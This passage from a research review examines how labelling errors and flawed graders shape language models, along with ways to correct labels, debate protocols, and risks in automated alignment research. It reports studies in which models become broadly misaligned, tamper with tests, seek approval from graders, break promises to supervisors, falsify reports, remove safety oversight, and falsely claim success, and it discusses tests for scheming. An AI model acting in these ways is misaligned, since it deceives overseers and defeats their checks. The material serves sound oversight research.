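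Wang and colleagues found, though, that scores alone can make a model misaligned. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with an automated grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law or car maintenance. The model received only a score for each answer, yet in many cases it became misaligned on unrelated questions, especially in a version without safety training. The grader was deliberately wrong about nearly everything, so its feedback was worse than chance across a whole subject. Contractors' labels are unlikely to be that bad except on a narrow slice of the data.

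### How much of the data has to be wrong

Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong examples in a dataset of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared at 75% and was mild. The feature linked to questionable characters became more active at 5%, before their behavioural test detected anything. A developer with access to a model's internals might therefore get an early warning.

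Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time after training on a mixture with 20% insecure code. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the mixture was insecure code.

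They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish. The model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Only 20% of the recipes were poisonous, but these included every fish recipe, and the model could tell which recipes were for fish. Standard test questions would have missed the problem with fish. It is unknown whether contractors' errors on a badly labelled slice of the data would cause misalignment on that slice, but a developer who wanted to find out should use test questions that resemble it.

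*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) also varied the share of wrong examples, but it deserves little weight. It describes the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data as insignificant in its results section but dramatic in its conclusion. Two of its three authors worked for a company that sells training data.

### Do careless errors act like harmful ones?

Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also found that subtle errors in mathematics, coding and medicine often increased dishonesty about as much as severe ones.

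*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found, by contrast, that data written in an evil character's voice caused strong misalignment, while incorrect advice caused almost none. Part of the disagreement may arise because one test measured explicit malice and another measured dishonesty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that reported rates depend on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability.

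Subtle errors can be deliberate. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote the wrong advice because the researchers asked for it. If advice is confidently wrong in every example and never corrected, it may still look like the work of someone who means harm.

The closest test of honest mistakes is in an appendix to the same paper. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on material that people had written for ordinary purposes, including 6,000 functions with security holes from real software and 5,039 poor answers to maths questions. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but those models also gave garbled ones. Among models that remained coherent and had received safety training, misalignment stayed below 1%. Training on flawed material produced only slightly more misalignment than training on sound material, and not consistently. The feature linked to questionable characters was barely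 active.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training did worse. It already gave harmful answers to 7% of test questions, sometimes recommending suicide to people with everyday problems. Training it on people's writing made harmful answers up to three times as common. This happened even when the writing was sound, so the writers' mistakes can't be the main explanation.

These results favour Christiano, because people's actual mistakes changed a model's character far less than errors produced on request. But the data came from public sources and included no contractors' choices between two answers. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that human data could cause emergent misalignment, particularly if more of it were clearly malicious.

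They also tested a grader with an unintentional flaw. A model related to o3-mini was learning to program, and the grader failed to notice when the model tampered with the tests meant to check its work. By the end of training, the model was attempting to cheat about 80% of the time. It scored zero on the main measure of misalignment, but the flawed grading had effects beyond cheating on tests. The model was more likely than one trained with a stricter grader to pretend it had used a tool it didn't have, and to remove safety oversight when this helped it reach an objective.

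Emergent misalignment also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also found that the original result depended on the questions. Eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while 48 questions chosen in advance gave 6%.

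In the experiments, the misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the performance. But larger models were more susceptible, so the problem may be more common than it looks in the small models that researchers can afford to study.

### Models that side with the grader

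A model may learn what its labellers reward and aim for that, even if it doesn't resemble them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

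Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and users or developers preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. The model was reward-seeking to the extent that both copies followed the grader's supposed preference.

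When the researchers trained models to please a known party, the method identified that party in most tests. However, a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership. The balance between users and leadership changed much less.

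In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In each case, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences in the documents. The late version's honesty depended largely on whether the grader appeared to prefer honesty. The early and late versions differed in a similar way in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

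The evidence comes from a single run, mostly short programming tasks, and an automated grader. The fictional documents may also have had unintended effects. The claim that contractors' labels would produce the same tendency is an inference.

Reward-seeking can develop even if the grader makes no mistakes, but mistakes probably make it more likely. If contractors choose a copied summary over a better one 75% of the time, training rewards a model for learning what contractors prefer rather than for writing the better summary. Labels can have this effect even when they are no worse than chance, as in the earlier example of length.

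An experiment with deliberately flawed grading fits this account. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks that they could pass by tampering with the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far these models shifted towards the grader's supposed style. The average shift was 86 percentage points for the one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 before this training, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 before.

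The most plausible route from labelling errors to a malign system is that the model learns to aim at approval. Wanting approval isn't bad in itself, but the late version of o3 sometimes recognised the conflict in its written reasoning and broke its promise anyway. That comes close to what Christiano meant by a malign failure. His worry about optimised outputs also applies, since a model that aims at approval has a reason to find whatever sways H.

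### Questions for grading a discovered error

No test can prove that a system is benign, but some questions help to tell whether it has only learned a bad habit or is malign. They are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to answer.

1. **Could a well-meaning person have made this mistake?** Haste and ignorance are less alarming than a contractor who picks the worst answer on purpose. If the reason for an unusual label is legitimate, as it was in the security class, the training examples should include it.
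2. **How wrong are the labels on the affected slice?** If they are mostly wrong, the developer should test the model with questions that resemble the slice, and include questions about honesty and safety as well as the original task.
3. **How many later decisions depend on this judgement?** An error in how H divides questions will recur throughout an amplification scheme, while an error about one tax form may never matter again.
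4. **Can the model bring about the conditions in which labellers fail?** Labellers may misjudge certain questions from users, but the model can't choose those questions. It can choose to write a padded or overconfident answer, and then the 1% calculation gives no protection.
5. **Do errors on unrelated questions favour the same outcome?** A shared cue, such as length, may explain them. If they consistently help one company, or reduce people's ability to supervise the model, the developer should look for a goal.
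6. **What happens when the cue is gone?** The developer can remove the padding or the extra decimals without training the model further. If the model reaches the same outcome by another method, the problem is more than a habit.
7. **Does the behaviour change with what the model believes about its grader?** A model that is honest only when it expects the grader to reward honesty has failed, even if every answer in the ordinary tests was honest.

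An unfavourable answer to any of the first four questions is a reason to correct the labels and test the model more widely. An unfavourable answer to any of the last three is a reason to stop training and keep the model out of use while the developer investigates, because the model may pass the tests of a correction even if the correction has failed.

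## Correcting the errors found and allowing for those not found

To correct a systematic error, the developer has to stop labellers from making it and deal with the labels they have already supplied. New instructions take a few hours to write, coaching takes longer, and relabelling can take hundreds of hours of expert work. Dropping or reversing labels takes little work, but a mistake throws away good labels or turns right ones into wrong ones.

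A developer should test any remedy on new items, because the worst score in a set of tests is usually partly due to bad luck. Suppose labellers are right 60% of the time on each of 20 slices, and the developer checks 80 items in each. By chance, the worst slice will score about 50%. If the developer coaches the labellers on that slice and retests them, their accuracy will seem to rise by ten points even if they learned nothing.

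### Rewriting the instructions

New instructions work when labellers would apply the right standard if they knew it. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues were concerned that labellers would mark down some news summaries for choppy sentences, because the summaries had started out as bullet points. The researchers therefore told labellers to give less weight to how smoothly the summaries read.

A simple rule can also create a new systematic error. The same project's instructions for rating accuracy capped the score at five out of seven if a summary contained anything not in the original text. Labellers can apply that rule consistently, but it penalises true background facts as well as invented ones.

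New instructions do not correct labels that people have already given. The 2020 team trained each reward model on all the labels it had collected so far. A developer who does the same should record which version of the instructions each label followed, then relabel the affected slice or leave out its older labels.

### Coaching labellers on disputed cases

Coaching helps when labellers have read the rule but apply it badly. In the 2020 project, 10% to 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers could use these to find disagreements and show them to the labellers.

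The examples should include mistakes in both directions. In the earlier copying example, contractors were right 95% of the time when the copied summary was better and 25% of the time when it was worse. Suppose the developer coaches them only on the second kind of case, and they become suspicious of all copying. Their accuracy might fall to 50% on the first kind and rise to 85% on the second. If the two kinds are equally common, overall accuracy rises from 60% to 67.5%, so the coaching looks successful, but the contractors are now biased against copied summaries instead of towards them.

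Badly chosen examples can make a labeller worse. Min and colleagues used influence functions to pick examples that brought their simulated labeller, Bob, closer to the expert. When they instead picked examples by their similarity to the expert's, Bob's agreement with the expert fell. Even the influence-function method raised the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. Bob also learned unusually well, because a program adjusted his priorities using thousands of examples, whereas a real contractor would study only a few.

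Coaching can also teach labellers to defer to the researchers. If their jobs depend on agreeing with the researchers, labellers have a reason to give the answer they think the researchers would give, even when they believe it is wrong. Labellers should therefore be able to dispute a trusted answer, and the developer should correct the answer if the labellers are right.

### Relabelling the affected slice

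Having experts relabel existing data is the most dependable way to repair it, provided they don't share the original labellers' error. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 comparisons, and in 2,000 of them exactly one of the two summaries copies its source. If an expert needs ten minutes per comparison, relabelling only those 2,000 takes about 330 hours, compared with more than 8,000 for the whole dataset.

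The developer could save some time by relabelling only the comparisons in which contractors chose the copy. If their errors follow the earlier pattern, there are 1,700 of these, and they contain 750 of the 800 errors. But the 50 remaining errors would all count against copying, which would create a small bias in the other direction. Relabelling the other 300 comparisons would avoid this bias and take about 50 more hours.

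Software that finds the slice by looking for identical sentences will miss a summary that changes one word in each. The labels on such near-copies will still be wrong, and training may push the model towards producing them. The experts should therefore also relabel some near-copies, and the developer should check whether the next model produces more of them.

### Reweighting or dropping labellers

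If labellers err independently, the best weight for the vote of someone who is right with probability p is

ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives a weight of 2.2 to a labeller who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 at 60%, zero at 50% and −1.1 at 25%. A negative weight counts the labeller's votes in reverse. Dropping a labeller is the same as giving them a weight of zero, which is ideal only if they are guessing.

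Even if every label counts equally, adding a few weak labels improves the average as long as their reliability, 2p − 1, where p is the chance that a label is right, is more than about half that of the rest. On the earlier estimate, OpenAI's 2020 labellers were right about 82% of the time, so labels from someone who was right more than about 66% of the time would still have been worth keeping.

The 2020 results fit this calculation. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers record their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each labeller, they found the confidence level above which the labeller should agree with the researchers 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful than those above it, but including them still improved the reward model. Leaving out labellers who often disagreed with the researchers didn't help either. In general, they found that filtering the data made the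 reward model less accurate.

That finding has limits. The project had already dismissed its worst performers, so the filters had few very bad labellers left to remove. The researchers also probably measured accuracy on the contractors' own labels. If so, a filter that removed a shared bias would have made the reward model look less accurate, because the test labels contained the same bias.

The 2020 result seems to conflict with Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that removing inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. They used a dataset in which 100 people had rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings, and called people with a high ratio inconsistent.

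To see how much this mattered, they simulated panels of five raters and recorded whether most members rated a prompt above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The total of 28 would account for the 18.6% if the test covered 150 prompts, in which case removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes may have had little to do with consistency, because any new panel can change the verdict on a close case. A comparison with a random half of the raters would have shown how many.

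The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. The overall average is halfway between the two, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.5 points. This would make the standard stricter, which may not be what the developer intended. Raters with good judgement can also look inconsistent, because a theme such as self-harm includes both dangerous requests and requests for help, which they may rate very differently.

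The two projects' findings are compatible because OpenAI tested whether filtering improved a reward model, while Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether it changed verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave the effect of filtering on reward models as an open question.

It may be better to filter out inconsistently rated items than to filter out raters. One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This suggests that the rater had no real preference about greetings, but their other ratings may still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate group of bad raters, and raters' backgrounds and personalities explained almost none of the differences in consistency. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to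 a $5,000 project.

Dropping the contractors who misjudge copying would lose many useful labels to remove a few bad ones, so correcting their copying comparisons would be better. Corrections specific to one person require knowing who gave each label, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably include this.

### Reversing labels that are below chance

If labellers are right on only 25% of a slice of the data, reversing their labels makes 75% of them right with almost no extra work. This works only if the developer can identify the slice without knowing the correct answers. It could work for labels from a contractor who deliberately picks the worse answer, or for labels on a topic where most labellers believe a myth.

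Reversing labels doesn't work for the copying error. In an unchecked comparison, the developer knows that one summary copies but not which is worse. Contractors were right in 96 (60%) of the 160 comparisons in which exactly one summary copied. Reversing all 160 labels would cut accuracy to 40%. Reversing only the 136 that favoured the copy would cut it to 50%, because 76 of them were right.

Correcting the reward model's scores is more promising. By the formula that InstructGPT used, the contractors' choices correspond to about 2.0 points for copying and 0.9 for being the better summary. If copying deserves no credit in itself, the developer can subtract 2.0 points from the score of every summary that copies. With only 160 trusted comparisons, the 2.0-point estimate has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Subtracting too much would teach the model to avoid quoting even when a quotation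 is the best choice.

Reversing suspicious labels automatically is also risky. Min and colleagues used influence functions to identify the most harmful labels and reversed them, and the reward model became more accurate on their validation sets. But they had used the same sets to choose which labels to reverse, so some improvement was likely. People reviewed 100 of the flagged Anthropic labels, and reversing them all would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only nine.

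### Letting the sceptic overwrite some answers

Two people who check the same labels separately can estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 30, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the errors, there are 50 in total, of which the two people together have found 38 and missed 12. But this estimate is too low if both people tend to overlook the same errors. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, still lists systematic human error as a problem for researchers to solve.

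Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposed a way to tolerate errors without finding them. It applies to *debate*, a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check in full. One AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to show that it is false. They narrow their disagreement to smaller questions that a person can answer. The debate is a shortcut for a much longer process in which people would answer every relevant question.

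Irving explains in a comment that systematic human bias could make even that longer process give an unsafe answer. A well-run debate would then reach the same unsafe answer with less effort.

His proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. If μ is the distribution from which the questions come, the assumption is

Pr(people are wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

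The debate then has an extra rule.

1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ.
2. If the debate reaches a question in that set, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
3. On every other question, the person's answer stands.

If the assumption is true, Bob could choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers, and an argument that depends on people's mistakes would then fail. Alice can win only with an argument that holds whichever questions Bob corrects.

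As a toy case, suppose there are 100 equally likely questions and ε is 3%, so Bob can overwrite three answers. Alice claims that a bridge design is safe. Each question asks whether one inspection supports her claim, and the majority answer decides.

| Alice's argument | People's answers, for and against | After Bob overwrites up to three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection | 1–0 | 0–1 | Alice loses |
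| Five inspections | 5–0 | 2–3 | Alice loses |
| Seven inspections | 7–0 | 4–3 | Alice wins |
| Seven inspections, with three mistakes in her favour | 5–2 | 2–5 | Alice loses |

In the last row, the correct answers are 2–5, and Bob wins by restoring them. Alice also loses with five inspections, even if every answer is correct. The rule makes it harder to win with a false claim, but it also rejects true claims that lack enough independent support.

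Irving's result assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. Real debaters could allow only for sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. Bob also can't list in advance all the questions he would overwrite, because there are too many to consider. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff starts afresh each time, so earlier questions can't affect his decisions. The developer samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't overwrite a larger share than he is allowed. Cliff would still need to plan a great deal in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid this.

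### Choosing ε and the questions it covers

The first difficulty is deciding which questions to include when measuring the error rate, ε. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those trained debaters put to them. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but Alice could learn to steer debates towards that 1%. If 90% of the questions in a debate came from that 1%, people would be wrong at least 90% of the time.

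The developer can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know what people's normal questions are. With either set, the developer is still assuming a limit on people's errors. An estimate based on the debaters' questions could also go out of date as training changes what they ask.

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised the second difficulty in a comment on Irving's post. He asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions that matter have no source of true answers. Irving gave two replies.

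The first was to put more effort into answering some of the questions, for example by giving them to a team of experts with more time, and to compare the results with people's usual answers. This requires knowing μ, which Irving admitted is hard. If the developer can sample from μ, and experts find no errors in 300 answers, the error rate is probably below 1%. But that figure would not include errors that the experts share with everyone else.

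The second option was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving said this "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as possible while the system can still make useful progress, which may be less than people's error rate requires.

Dai also doubted that many claims could survive Bob's overwriting. He imagined replacing the human judge with a device that always correctly reports whether a computer program will eventually stop. The questions about any one program are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer. Alice would then win only if she could prove her case without the device.

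The same problem could affect the bridge. If there were a million questions instead of 100, Bob could overwrite the answers to 30,000 of them, possibly including every question about bridges. Irving's replies did not address this objection. Counting only the questions that come up in debates about bridges would give Bob fewer answers to overwrite, but the developer would then have to show that people's errors are just as rare on that narrower set.

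The later paper *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) also tolerates errors, but checks the result without Bob. It considers computations whose result stays the same if any fraction ε of people's answers change. For these, someone can verify one AI system's work by checking 1/ε answers, ignoring constant factors. If ε is 1%, that means on the order of 100 checks, even for a computation with 10,000 questions. Here ε is a fraction of the questions the computation actually asks, so there is no need to guess what people's normal questions are.

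The checker can check fewer answers only if the result is robust. If any single wrong answer could change the result, the checker would have to check all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote. Rephrasing may help if the wording caused a mistake, but neither method corrects a mistaken belief that most people share.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026) introduces another debate protocol, for problems that split into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way. Li proves that no protocol can do better on these problems if it uses people only as a source of answers. To improve on it, a developer would have to use knowledge of how people reach their answers, such as which features mislead them.

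### Undetected errors in automated alignment research

Some developers hope that AI systems will take over much of the research on making later systems safe, where undetected errors would be particularly dangerous. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to estimate the probability that the next isn't *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that the plan could go disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research are honest.

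They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a test of honesty reveals about a system's behaviour in the real world. Agents trained on people's judgements of such work will learn to make mistakes that people approve of, so human reviewers are likely to miss them. Agents may also make mistakes that a person never would, which reviewers wouldn't think to look for. In a hypothetical example, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test can tell from the name that it is being tested.

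The individual studies could all be sound and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a safe system always passes a study and a scheming system passes half the time. If the chance of scheming is 50% at the start, ten independent passes reduce it to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on the same false assumption, which would let any system pass. Ten passes then reduce the chance of scheming only to about 9%, and more studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it further. An assessor who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90.

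Human researchers share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be more correlated because the agents share training data and often weights. They note that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but in AI safety research the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

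The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often such errors occur or show that AI agents make more of them than people do. People have already caught most of the errors it cites in current systems. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could provide better evidence. In one, an AI agent hides errors in a collection of research papers, and a team with AI assistance tries to find them. In another, non-experts use an oversight method on problems that experts can already judge. A developer could test labelling in the same way, by planting realistic errors in a batch and counting how many the reviewers catch. The result would apply only to the kinds of error the developer thought to plant.
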